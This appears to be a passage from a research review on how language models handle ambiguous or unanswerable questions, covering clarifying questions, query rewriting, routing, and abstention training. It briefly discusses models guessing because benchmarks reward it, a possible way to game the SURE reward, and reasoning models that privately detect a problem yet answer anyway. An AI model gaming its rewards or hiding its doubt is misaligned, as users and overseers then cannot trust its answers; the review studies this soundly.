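Users generally like being asked clarifying questions when the questions are relevant. Sayres and colleagues at Google ran four studies with 163 people in total, who brought their own health questions. In the first study, eight of ten participants preferred an assistant that spent several turns asking questions over one that answered immediately. In the last, 130 people tried both ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version developed to ask questions. They rated the version that asked questions as more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use in future.

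The placement of questions also matters. In the second study, the assistant put its questions in the middle or at the end of long answers, and only one participant in ten replied to them directly. One participant thought they were rhetorical. The version in the last study therefore showed its questions in a separate column from the answer, so part of its advantage may come from the layout. None of these studies measured whether the answers were more accurate.

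In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what people do after answering a clarifying question. Their 180 participants each made three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. One of the three recommendations met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. For example, the assistant might recommend a lock that participants could install themselves, as they wanted, but that took two weeks to arrive.

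| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Only 17% of those who answered questions agreed that doing so took extra effort. But the researchers had screened the questions for relevance, and there were only two per task, so this is weak evidence of how people would respond to an assistant that asks about half of all requests.

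The rise in accepted errors is more worrying, but part of it may have occurred because people in the group without questions received recommendations based on randomly chosen preferences, which gave them more reason to request changes. The difference in how often people spotted the error was not statistically significant.

Participants who answered questions accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the error was in a part that a question had covered, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Answering a question about installation apparently made them less likely to check the installation date. This is a drawback of asking that operators could easily miss and that the simple rule leaves out. Zheng and colleagues suggest running extra automatic checks on the parts of an answer that build on the user's replies.

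## Rewriting, splitting up and routing hard questions before answering

Clarifying questions take up the user's time, so many systems try to handle hard questions without them. They can rewrite a question, split it into smaller ones or use more computation to answer it.

### Rewriting a question to make it explicit

Rewriting works best when the missing detail is already in the conversation. In an example from Tanjim and colleagues, a user of a marketing assistant first asks "What is a segment?" and then "How many do I have?" A language model reads both messages and rewrites the second as a question about how many segments the user has. The system then uses the rewritten question to search and answer.

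If a question leaves out a detail and the conversation doesn't supply it, the rewriter has to guess. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) estimates how much a correct guess would help.

1. A small model, Qwen3-4B, sorted 3,824 questions from four benchmarks into fully specified and underspecified ones.
2. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the questions without any documents.
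3. Each model then rewrote the underspecified questions. Its instructions were to keep the core intent, add the necessary context and remove anything unclear. It also received the correct answer.
4. Each model answered the questions that the other one had rewritten.

The sorting model labelled 16% to 53% of each dataset's questions as underspecified, with TriviaQA the lowest and FRAMES the highest. These shares are rough, because the model was right on only 77% of 150 questions that an expert checked. The table shows accuracy on the underspecified questions, as scored by a model judge.

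| Benchmark | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58.0% | 73.4% | 54.9% | 68.1% |
| HotpotQA | 42.2% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 60.5% |
| TriviaQA | 84.3% | 92.8% | 84.3% | 87.6% |
| FRAMES | 27.2% | 51.5% | 42.0% | 54.6% |

A real system would gain less, since its rewriter wouldn't know the answer. Some of the rewrites also answered part of the question. For example, one FRAMES question asked who was king of Siam during the sixth-deadliest single-day terrorist attack in American history. The rewrite identified the attack as the Bath School bombing of 1927, which is the hardest part to work out.

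The question in the paper's title shows how a rewrite can commit the model to the wrong reading. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, which is reasonable if "the championship" means the Championship, English football's second division. The benchmark's answer was Manchester City. The rewriter therefore changed the question to ask which Premier League club had the highest revenue, and GPT-4o gave the expected answer. The rewrite settled both the league and the meaning of "richest". A user who meant the second division would get an answer about the wrong league, and a grounding check would pass it if the documents were about Premier League revenue.

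Models can't be relied on to guess missing or unclear details correctly. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) removed or obscured one key detail in requests to research agents, and for a large share of them, the answers covered less of what the user needed.

### Rewrites that lose part of the question

A rewrite can also make a clear question worse. In an example from *Fishing for Answers* (2025), a user who left a company three years ago asked whether they could still recover their housing fund contributions. The model instead searched for the time limits on withdrawals after resignation and found the wrong rules.

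*Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (Kotte, 2026) measured how rewriting questions affects document search. A small model, Ministral 8B, rewrote nearly every question in three collections, with instructions to preserve the intent and add relevant context. A standard score for how high relevant documents rank in the results fell by 9.0% on finance questions, rose by 5.1% on COVID-19 questions and hardly changed on scientific claims. The COVID-19 result is uncertain because that set has only 50 questions.

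The wording of the documents explains much of the difference. Changing "2019-nCOV" to "COVID-19" helped because most of the papers use the second name. But when the rewriter changed "transfer stock into my Roth IRA" to "rollover stock", the search no longer found a document that used only the word "transfer". In another case, the rewriter added "in e-commerce platforms" to a question about personal finance.

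Telling the rewriter to keep all technical terms and add no new constraints reduced the share of finance questions harmed by rewriting from 35% to 24%. Kotte also tried to predict which rewrites would do harm, but the AUROC was only 0.59. An operator whose users already phrase questions the way the documents do should probably not rewrite those questions.

Even after a user has clarified a question, adding the clarification to the original wording is safer than rewriting the question. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) tested this on models that turn requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the older Claude Haiku 4.5. When the prompt contained the original request plus one sentence stating the intended reading, 80.7% of the results were correct.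 When a model first merged the request and the clarification into a new standalone question, accuracy was 10.5 percentage points lower.

The rewritten question usually kept the clarification. Most errors caused by rewriting came from dropping something else, such as a formula or a column the user wanted in the output. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) reports a similar failure on reasoning problems. Some rewrites helped by spelling out a condition the model had overlooked, but others shortened the problem so much that they removed a necessary quantity and turned a right answer into a wrong one.

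### Writing a version for each reading

A system can write out every reading of an ambiguous question instead of choosing one. Xu and colleagues give the example of a request for "the average rental price per day" of a set of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. The average of the two daily prices is ($3 + $1)/2 = $2.00, but the total price divided by the total number of days is $12/8 = $1.50. All four models gave the first kind of average for this request, and only Claude Sonnet 5.5 also gave the second.

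Their method, Decide-Then-Answer, works as follows.

1. The model lists the readings of the request and writes each one as a full request.
2. If there is only one, the model answers it.
3. If there are more, the model answers each in a separate call, up to a maximum of four.
4. The system runs every query on the database and merges identical results.
5. The user sees the first answer, with the others as alternatives.

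With this method, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both readings for 78 of 111 requests that had two valid readings, compared with 64 when a single prompt asked it for an answer and any alternatives. GPT-6 Sol improved from 47 to 62. The models could usually compute the second reading when asked, so they mostly failed by not mentioning it. In a simulated conversation, the method also needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question. The simulated user always recognised the intended reading, which a real user may not.

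This helps only if the model thinks of the right reading. The question must also have only a few possible readings, so it wouldn't suit one like "Who was the president?"

### Splitting a question into parts

Some complex questions are clear but require several facts. The system can split such a question into simpler ones, answer them in order and combine the results. For example, "What country was the author of the play *Candida* a citizen of?" can be answered by first identifying the author and then finding the author's citizenship.

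1. "Who wrote *Candida*?" The answer is Bernard Shaw.
2. The system puts that name into the next question, "What country was Bernard Shaw a citizen of?" The answer is Ireland.

If the first step returned Oscar Wilde instead, the second could be right about Wilde and still be no use to the user.

If each of *n* steps is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent and never corrected, the whole chain is right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, a two-step chain is right about 90% of the time, a five-step chain 77% and a ten-step chain 60%. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) also describes how a small error rate per step makes overall success fall rapidly.

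Real chains can do better than this. For *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 967 four-step questions and tested models on each step. Three commercial models, answering without writing out their reasoning, got 85% to 91% of the answers right on each of the first three steps. On the last step, models were wrong 28.3% of the time when given the correct earlier answers and 33.0% when given their own. If every early mistake had ruined the final answer, only about half of the chains would have ended correctly, but 67% did. The steps were multiple-choice, which probably let models recover from some early mistakes, and an assistant that writes free text has no list of options to choose from.

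### Measured gains from splitting

Splitting a question into sub-questions helps weaker models much more than strong ones. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,433 questions without giving them any documents. They prepared and checked the sub-questions in advance, so bad splits couldn't affect the results. A model received either the whole question, all the sub-questions in one prompt, or one sub-question at a time in separate calls. The table shows accuracy on FRAMES.

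| Model | Whole question | Sub-questions in one prompt | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17.4% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.6% | 39.2% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7% | 72.0% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.4% | 72.1% | 65.9% |

The largest gain was on another dataset, Bamboogle, where separate calls raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from 31.7% to 61.0%. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models already work through the steps internally, so a ready-made plan adds little. Models from late 2026 probably gain even less.

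Separate calls may have hurt the stronger models because each call included the current sub-question but not the original question. Suppose a user asks which founding member of the European Union had the northernmost capital when the six countries signed the Treaty of Rome in 1957. If one sub-question is "What is the capital of Germany?", the reply is Berlin and the final answer is Germany. But West Germany's capital was then Bonn, so the right answer is the Netherlands. Including the original question in every call would give the model the date.

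A system that writes its own sub-questions can split the original question badly. *Reasoning in Trees* (2026) lists inaccurate splitting and early errors that carry forward as the two main causes of failure on complex questions. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that searching separately for each part and then re-ranking the passages improved both retrieval and answers. However, splitting an already precise question could bring in irrelevant passages.

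Splitting a question can help detect errors even when it doesn't improve the answer. Madhwal and colleagues had the model answer each question both whole and in parts, and replaced the answer with "I don't know" if the two results disagreed. This caught wrong answers better than standard uncertainty scores did. Like other consistency checks, it can miss errors, because a model that lacks a fact may make the same mistake both ways.

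### How a router judges difficulty

Routing sends easy questions to a fast, cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model or a slower reasoning mode. The router has to estimate difficulty before any model answers. According to *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), some routers use simple rules and others use a small trained model. One system, BEST-Route, uses such a model to choose both the answering model and how that model samples answers.

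Many routers pick the model with the highest value of

predicted accuracy − λ × predicted cost,

where λ sets how much accuracy the operator will give up to save money. Suppose a cheap model costs 0.2 cents per answer, a strong one costs 4 cents, and λ is 0.05 per cent spent.

| Question | Cheap model's accuracy | Strong model's accuracy | Cheap model's score | Strong model's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
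| Easy | 97% | 99% | 0.96 | 0.79 | Cheap |
| Hard | 40% | 80% | 0.39 | 0.60 | Strong |
| Very hard | 5% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.00 | Cheap |

A router may send a very hard question to the cheap model because the strong one is also likely to fail and costs 20 times as much. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, point out that the usual way of evaluating routers rewards this behaviour. It saves the operator money, but the user gets an answer that is almost certainly wrong, so it would be better for the system to abstain.

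### ChatGPT's router

ChatGPT is the best-known product with a router. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chooses between them. The router considers the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trains it on which responses people prefer, how often answers are correct and when users switch models. Switching is a useful signal only if users notice that an answer is poor, and a confident wrong answer gives them little reason to switch.

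OpenAI soon added manual modes to ChatGPT, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes as a shift away from automatic routing. In December 2025, according to Gizmodo, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of the free and Go plans to the reasoning model. These users got the fast model unless they selected reasoning, so they had to judge a question's difficulty themselves. For paying users, automatic switching became an optional setting in March 2026, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI still routes some questions automatically. Since September, ChatGPT Voice can hand searches and harder questions to GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6, according to OpenAI's release notes (2026).

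### When the router misjudges

Wang and colleagues tested six other commercial routers in 14 configurations on 800 benchmark tasks. They compared each configuration with choosing randomly between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, in proportions that made the total cost the same. No router did better than the random choice, and 13 of the 14 configurations did significantly worse. Microsoft Azure's router was less accurate than the random choice by 8.4 points in balanced mode and 2.2 points in quality mode.

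The routers' choices depended little on question difficulty. When two questions differed in difficulty and went to models of different strength, the harder question got the stronger model at most about 60% of the time. Most routers sent nearly all questions of one kind, such as those from a single benchmark, to the same model. This may send a simple question to an expensive model because it resembles a hard one, or a hard question to a cheap model because its subject is usually easy.

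*The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that routers picked a model that answered wrongly 5.3 to 12.1 times as often on hard questions as on easy ones. Part of this gap is due to how the paper defines a hard question. Few of the models answer it correctly, so a careless choice is more likely to be wrong. But the routers also barely adjusted for difficulty, choosing each model about as often on hard questions as on all questions. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) also found that several recent routers, including commercial ones, didn't reliably beat a simple baseline.

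Better routing may not help much if the cheap model is good. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Claude Opus 5 overall, at 4% of the cost. Wang and colleagues built a router for this pair. It sent harder questions to the stronger model more often, but its accuracy was no better than choosing between the two models at random. The tests used single English questions from benchmarks and didn't include ChatGPT's router, so they don't show how often that router makes mistakes.

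### How far longer reasoning helps

Writing out the steps helps models answer many-step questions, but the size of the gain depends on the test's answer format. Gu and colleagues tested models on four-step questions that were not split up, with and without written reasoning. The models either chose from four options or wrote an answer that had to match the expected text exactly.

| Model | Four options, no reasoning | Four options, with reasoning | Written answer, no reasoning | Written answer, with reasoning |
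|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 70.8% | 22.9% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4% | 73.1% | 20.7% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9% | 72.6% | 23.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.0% | 72.1% | 17.8% | 36.0% |

The gains on written answers were much smaller for three of the four models. Exact matching marks a right answer wrong if the wording differs, which may explain part of the gap. The multiple-choice options may also have helped the models check their reasoning, and users' questions don't come with options.

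Reasoning stopped helping when the model lacked the facts. It raised accuracy on the whole question by 21.9 points on average when a model could answer all four sub-questions separately, but lowered it by 0.7 points when the model got three of them wrong. Kelly and colleagues found a similar limit with images, where extra reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon far less than on symbolic puzzles.

*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) tested an older model, Qwen2.5, on problems that required increasing numbers of steps. A few types of error accounted for most of the decline in performance, while the others hardly became more common. If an operator can identify the step that fails, fixing that step may work better than asking for longer reasoning throughout.

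Tools can take over some of these steps. Gu and colleagues ask, for example, which Irish party was founded as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose three people from seven. Code can calculate that there are 35 ways, which gives 1933, and a search can find that the party is Fine Gael. Search can supply facts that reasoning alone can't, but it depends on a good query, so a careless rewrite of the question can cancel the benefit.

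These four-step questions came without documents, so the results don't show whether longer reasoning offsets the accuracy models lose on long inputs. Reasoning can't recover a passage that the system didn't retrieve or that it cut to fit the model's input limit. It also can't determine which meaning of an ambiguous question the user intended, and it made GPT-5.4-mini less likely to ask the user.

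## Training models to ask or decline

By default, most models rarely ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, but developers can train them to ask or to say they don't know. Developers first have to decide how much a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer are each worth.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Guessing never lowers a model's expected score, however unsure the model is.

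The team checked ten widely used tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may get a lower grade than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

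Some wrong answers originate earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if the text contains none. Most birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. Their result is roughly

hallucination rate ≥ share of training facts that appear exactly once.

If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, for example in an obituary, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem. Later training is supposed to correct these errors, but developers choose training methods partly by test scores.

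This explanation is plausible, but neither paper trains a model under different scoring rules, so they don't show how much changing the rules would reduce guessing.

### How a penalty sets a confidence threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, it earns on average

p − (1 − p)L,

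which is above zero when p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a threshold t, the test needs a penalty of L = t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2, which must be a misprint, since a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score, p = 0.6 | Average score, p = 0.8 | Average score, p = 0.95 |
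|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues suggest adding penalties for wrong answers to existing tests and stating them in each question. A model given the penalty can guess when wrong answers aren't penalized and abstain when the penalty is high. If the penalty is hidden, a model suited to one penalty will abstain too often or too rarely under another. Users rarely state how confident a model should be before it answers, though, so the operator of a product would have to specify this in the model's instructions.

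Developers' guidance can leave open how confident a model should be before it answers. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI specifies only that a correct answer is better than no answer, and no answer is better than a wrong one. Every confidence threshold between 0 and 1 is consistent with that ranking, so it doesn't determine whether a model should answer when it is 60% sure.

### Four models under a stated penalty

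Kalai and colleagues tested four models on SimpleQA, first with no scoring rule in the question. They then added a consistency check, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. The percentages of wrong answers and abstentions below follow from the paper's accuracy figures and its scores with a one-point penalty.

| Model | Right / wrong / abstained, default | Right / wrong / abstained, with the check |
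|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

Only Claude Opus 4.5 abstained often by default. The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44 to 14 per 100 questions and its right answers by seven. It lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

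The check improved every model's score when the stated penalty was one, three or nine points. Every score also improved with no penalty, but in that case the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers and never abstains, so the result doesn't show that abstaining is compatible with high accuracy.

Stating the penalty helped even without the check. With a one-point penalty, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But without the check, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points, so they would have done better to abstain every time. A negative score with a three-point penalty means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

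These were the leading models of late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The questions were also hard, and each had a single short answer, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use.

The scoring rule has a more basic gap with ambiguous questions. Kalai and colleagues describe a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Their definition of an error doesn't cover this case, because nothing in the question or the answer reveals the mistake. The rule also counts a request for more context as an abstention, so a well-chosen clarifying question scores no higher than "I don't know".

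### Scoring a question by the conversation that follows

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) score clarifying questions separately. They suspect that models rarely ask because the people who rate replies for training see only one reply at a time. A complete answer tends to look better than a question, even when it assumes the wrong interpretation of the request. Their method continues the conversation before rating the reply.

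1. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer to a user's question.
2. For each correct answer in the dataset, a second model plays a user who wants that answer and replies to each clarifying question.
3. A model gives a final answer based on the reply.
4. Each of the seven responses is worth the share of simulated users who end up with the answer they wanted.
5. If a clarifying question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer ranks higher.
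6. Training then makes the model more likely to write the higher-ranked response in each pair and less likely to write the lower-ranked one.

For example, suppose two users ask who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, one meaning the 1967 film and the other the 2016 film. The direct answer "Scarlett Johansson" is correct only for the second user, so it scores 0.5. Asking which film the user means scores 1 if the model can then answer correctly for both. If it can answer correctly only for the 2016 film, asking also scores 0.5, and the method favors the direct answer in a tie to prevent needless questions.

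Zhang and colleagues trained three small models, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. GPT-4 wrote 8,800 clarifying questions as initial examples, half based on AmbigQA's annotated answers and half on answers from Llama 2. The test used 1,960 AmbigQA questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The scores are F1 values out of 100, which measure how well a model's final answers match the full set of correct ones.

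| Training | Share of questions on which the model asks | Llama 2 | Gemma | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 0% | 21.1 | 21.1 | 24.8 |
| Always ask; an ordinary reward model ranks the questions | 100% | 28.3 | 29.5 | 30.9 |
| Always ask; the rest of the conversation ranks the questions | 100% | 32.8 | 33.9 | 36.5 |
| Ask or answer; the rest of the conversation ranks both | 56–61% | 24.3 | 24.6 | 29.1 |

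Looking ahead in the conversation produced clarifying questions that were four to six points better than those from the ordinary reward model. But the models with the best scores asked a clarifying question every time, even for the 788 questions with only one answer. The models that could choose whether to ask kept less than half of the improvement over answering directly.

They were also poor at choosing when to ask. Llama 2's decisions matched the human labels for ambiguity 53.7% of the time, while random decisions with the same number of questions would have matched 52.1%. A separate classifier trained to decide matched 59.0%, but using it made the final answers slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues say their model asks when a reply would help it answer, which isn't always when people consider the question ambiguous.

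The simulated users may have made asking look too useful. GPT-4 played the user and could see the answer the user wanted. The researchers discarded any reply that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still contain hints. On questions with a single answer, where there should be nothing to clarify, always asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3. Hints probably account for some of that increase.

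The always-ask systems also used one model to ask and another to answer after the reply. Merging the two models lowered performance by 1.9 to 4.1 points, but the merged models still did much better than those that answered directly.

### Whose ambiguity to train on

Tang and colleagues distinguish between the answers that exist and the answers a model has learned. They found that stronger models can give more of the correct answers to AmbigQA questions, but that even the strongest they tested fell well short of the full set. Human labels can therefore teach a model to ask about readings it can't answer, and the model gains little from asking about those.

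An experiment by Zhang and colleagues provides some support for this. Llama 2's final score was 28.3 when the initial examples were based on its own answers and 25.9 when they were based on human annotations. The gains were smaller for Llama 3 (36.4 against 34.9) and Gemma (32.9 against 32.3), for which the examples came from another model. Using both sets worked best for all three.

Labels based on the model's own answers leave its blind spots in place, so a developer who wants the model to warn users about other readings of a question also needs the human labels.

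### Reasoning training and abstention

Training a model to reason at length can make it less likely to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) draws more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer from 20 datasets. One example is "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", which nobody can answer without knowing the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion or concern events after the model's training. Pointing out the problem, asking for the missing detail and saying "I don't know" all count as abstaining.

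The team compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B comes from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B comes from Qwen 2.5 32B. On questions where the models should have abstained, the reasoning versions did so 24% less often on average. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. Letting the models reason longer raised their accuracy on answerable questions but generally made them abstain less.

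In some cases, the reasoning expressed doubt but the final answer didn't. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem has no solution but fail to state this in their answers. Su and Cardie found a similar gap between judging a question ambiguous and asking about it.

Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one model, Tülu 3, through its training stages. Training after pretraining improved abstention overall, except on questions with missing context. But the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, reduced abstention. Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts this, since such a reward gives no credit for "I don't know".

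These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the direct comparison covers only two pairs. The judge that identified abstentions agreed with human labels 88% of the time. But *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when it compared reasoning and ordinary versions of newer models from six families. The ordinary versions did better on questions they should decline than on those they should answer, and the reasoning versions did worse.

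### Rewarding a model for stopping

Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that when a question lacked necessary information, the models had usually identified the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning. They kept reasoning anyway, and some made up a figure, such as a typical number of students on a campus. People in a comparison study spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

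The proposed remedy is a reward called SURE. While the model trains, a judge reads its reasoning and finds the first sentence that mentions missing information. If that is sentence k out of n, the reward is

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

where accuracy is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model notices in sentence 10 that it needs the dog's weight.

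- If it stops after sentence 12 and abstains, the reward is 0.92.
- If it continues to sentence 40 and then abstains, the reward is 0.63.
- If it continues to sentence 40 and guesses a dose, the reward is 0.13.

The model writes several replies to each question, and training makes it more likely to produce those that earn more reward than the group's average. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later instead of stopping sooner. The researchers checked and found that the model's reasoning became shorter and that it mentioned the gap at about the same point or earlier.

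Three of the trained models had about 4 billion parameters, and the fourth had 8 billion. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, many of them school mathematics problems with one number removed. The table compares the results of SURE and two simpler rewards, averaged over the four models.

| Reward | Tokens of reasoning, unanswerable questions | Tokens of reasoning, answerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
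|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| Accuracy, minus a penalty for length | 243 | 275 | −9 points |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points |

With SURE, the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained rose by 17.5 points according to the paper's results section, or by 14.7% according to its abstract. SURE also lowered accuracy by three points, much less than the nine points lost with the plain length penalty.

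However, shorter reasoning can't fully explain the increase in abstention, because the accuracy-only reward also made all four models abstain more and barely shortened their reasoning. Part of the increase evidently comes from including unanswerable questions in the training and rewarding the model for declining them. SURE's clearest advantage over the accuracy-only reward is that it saves computation.

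It is also uncertain how well the training carries over to other questions. The test questions came from the same two collections as the training questions, and every prompt warned the model that information might be missing. Users don't give that warning, and their questions are rarely textbook problems with a number removed.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

A high abstention rate on unanswerable questions isn't enough to show that training has worked, because a model that always declined would abstain on all of them. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses pairs of tasks, in which one version is complete and the other has a single change that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail. A model gets credit only if it carries out the first and declines the second. Always acting and always declining both score 0%, and a model that chooses at random can't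 exceed 25%.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 models did so in less than half. If a model's results on the two versions were independent, a score of 59.5% would require about 77% accuracy on each. Skill at carrying out tasks was a weak predictor of skill at holding back, so better general training may not fix the problem.

These tasks are for agents that use tools rather than for chat, but developers could score ambiguous questions the same way. They would pair each question with a clarified version, and a model would pass only if it asked for clarification on the ambiguous version and answered the clarified one. Zhang and colleagues' always-ask models would score zero because they would never answer the clarified version.

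### Internal directions for abstention

A model may decline because the question is ambiguous, because it lacks the knowledge or because the request is harmful. If all three kinds of declining depend on the same internal mechanism, training a model to do one kind more often could affect the others. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, tested this on two small models, mainly Qwen3-4B.

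They wrote pairs of requests that differ only in the reason to abstain.

| Reason to abstain | Should abstain | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" | The same question about "the 2006 film" |
| Missing knowledge | A question about who wrote an invented novel | The same question about *Pride and Prejudice* |
| Safety | A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock | A request for a tutorial on planning a week's meals |

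For each reason, the researchers averaged the model's activations over 64 requests of the first kind and subtracted the average over their 64 counterparts. The difference is a direction in activation space, and steering means adding a multiple of it to the activations, or subtracting one, while the model runs.

Adding a direction in the middle layers made the model abstain more, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Random directions had no clear effect. In one example, the model was asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance and confidently gave a wrong date. With the ambiguity direction added, it asked which bill the user meant. But for all three reasons, adding the direction also made the model decline more questions it should have answered.

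The three directions overlap only slightly. Their cosine similarity, which would be close to 0 for random directions, was 0.19 between missing knowledge and safety, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. The model therefore doesn't seem to have a single mechanism for abstaining, though the directions aren't fully separate. Itai and colleagues also cite a study of three other models in which refusals for safety and for lack of knowledge shared a large component, so the overlap may depend on the model or the method.

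Even a small overlap had side effects. Changing the safety or missing-knowledge direction affected abstention for both of the other reasons, while changing the ambiguity direction affected only abstention for missing knowledge. When the researchers subtracted the safety direction, the model invented an actress for a film character that doesn't exist, after first expressing doubt. Reducing needless safety refusals this way could therefore lead the model to make up more facts, and reducing needless "I don't know" replies could weaken its safety refusals.

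Ambiguity was the hardest of the three to detect in the activations. Harmful and harmless requests formed clearly separate groups in the middle layers, as did questions about invented and real things, but ambiguous and clear questions did not. This fits the modest results of the ambiguity predictors, which also use activations. Steering towards clarifying questions will therefore probably produce many unnecessary ones unless another method identifies the ambiguous questions.

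## Ambiguous instructions to agents that search and act

An agent is a language model that searches, runs code or uses tools over several steps to carry out a task. If it misreads an instruction, every later step builds on the mistake, and the user can't undo some of those steps, such as sending an email.

### One request with two meanings

Suppose a shop owner tells an agent on 15 December to email a £10 voucher to "last month's customers". This could mean everyone who ordered in November or everyone who ordered in the past 30 days. Say 1,200 people fit the first reading, 1,500 fit the second and 700 fit both.

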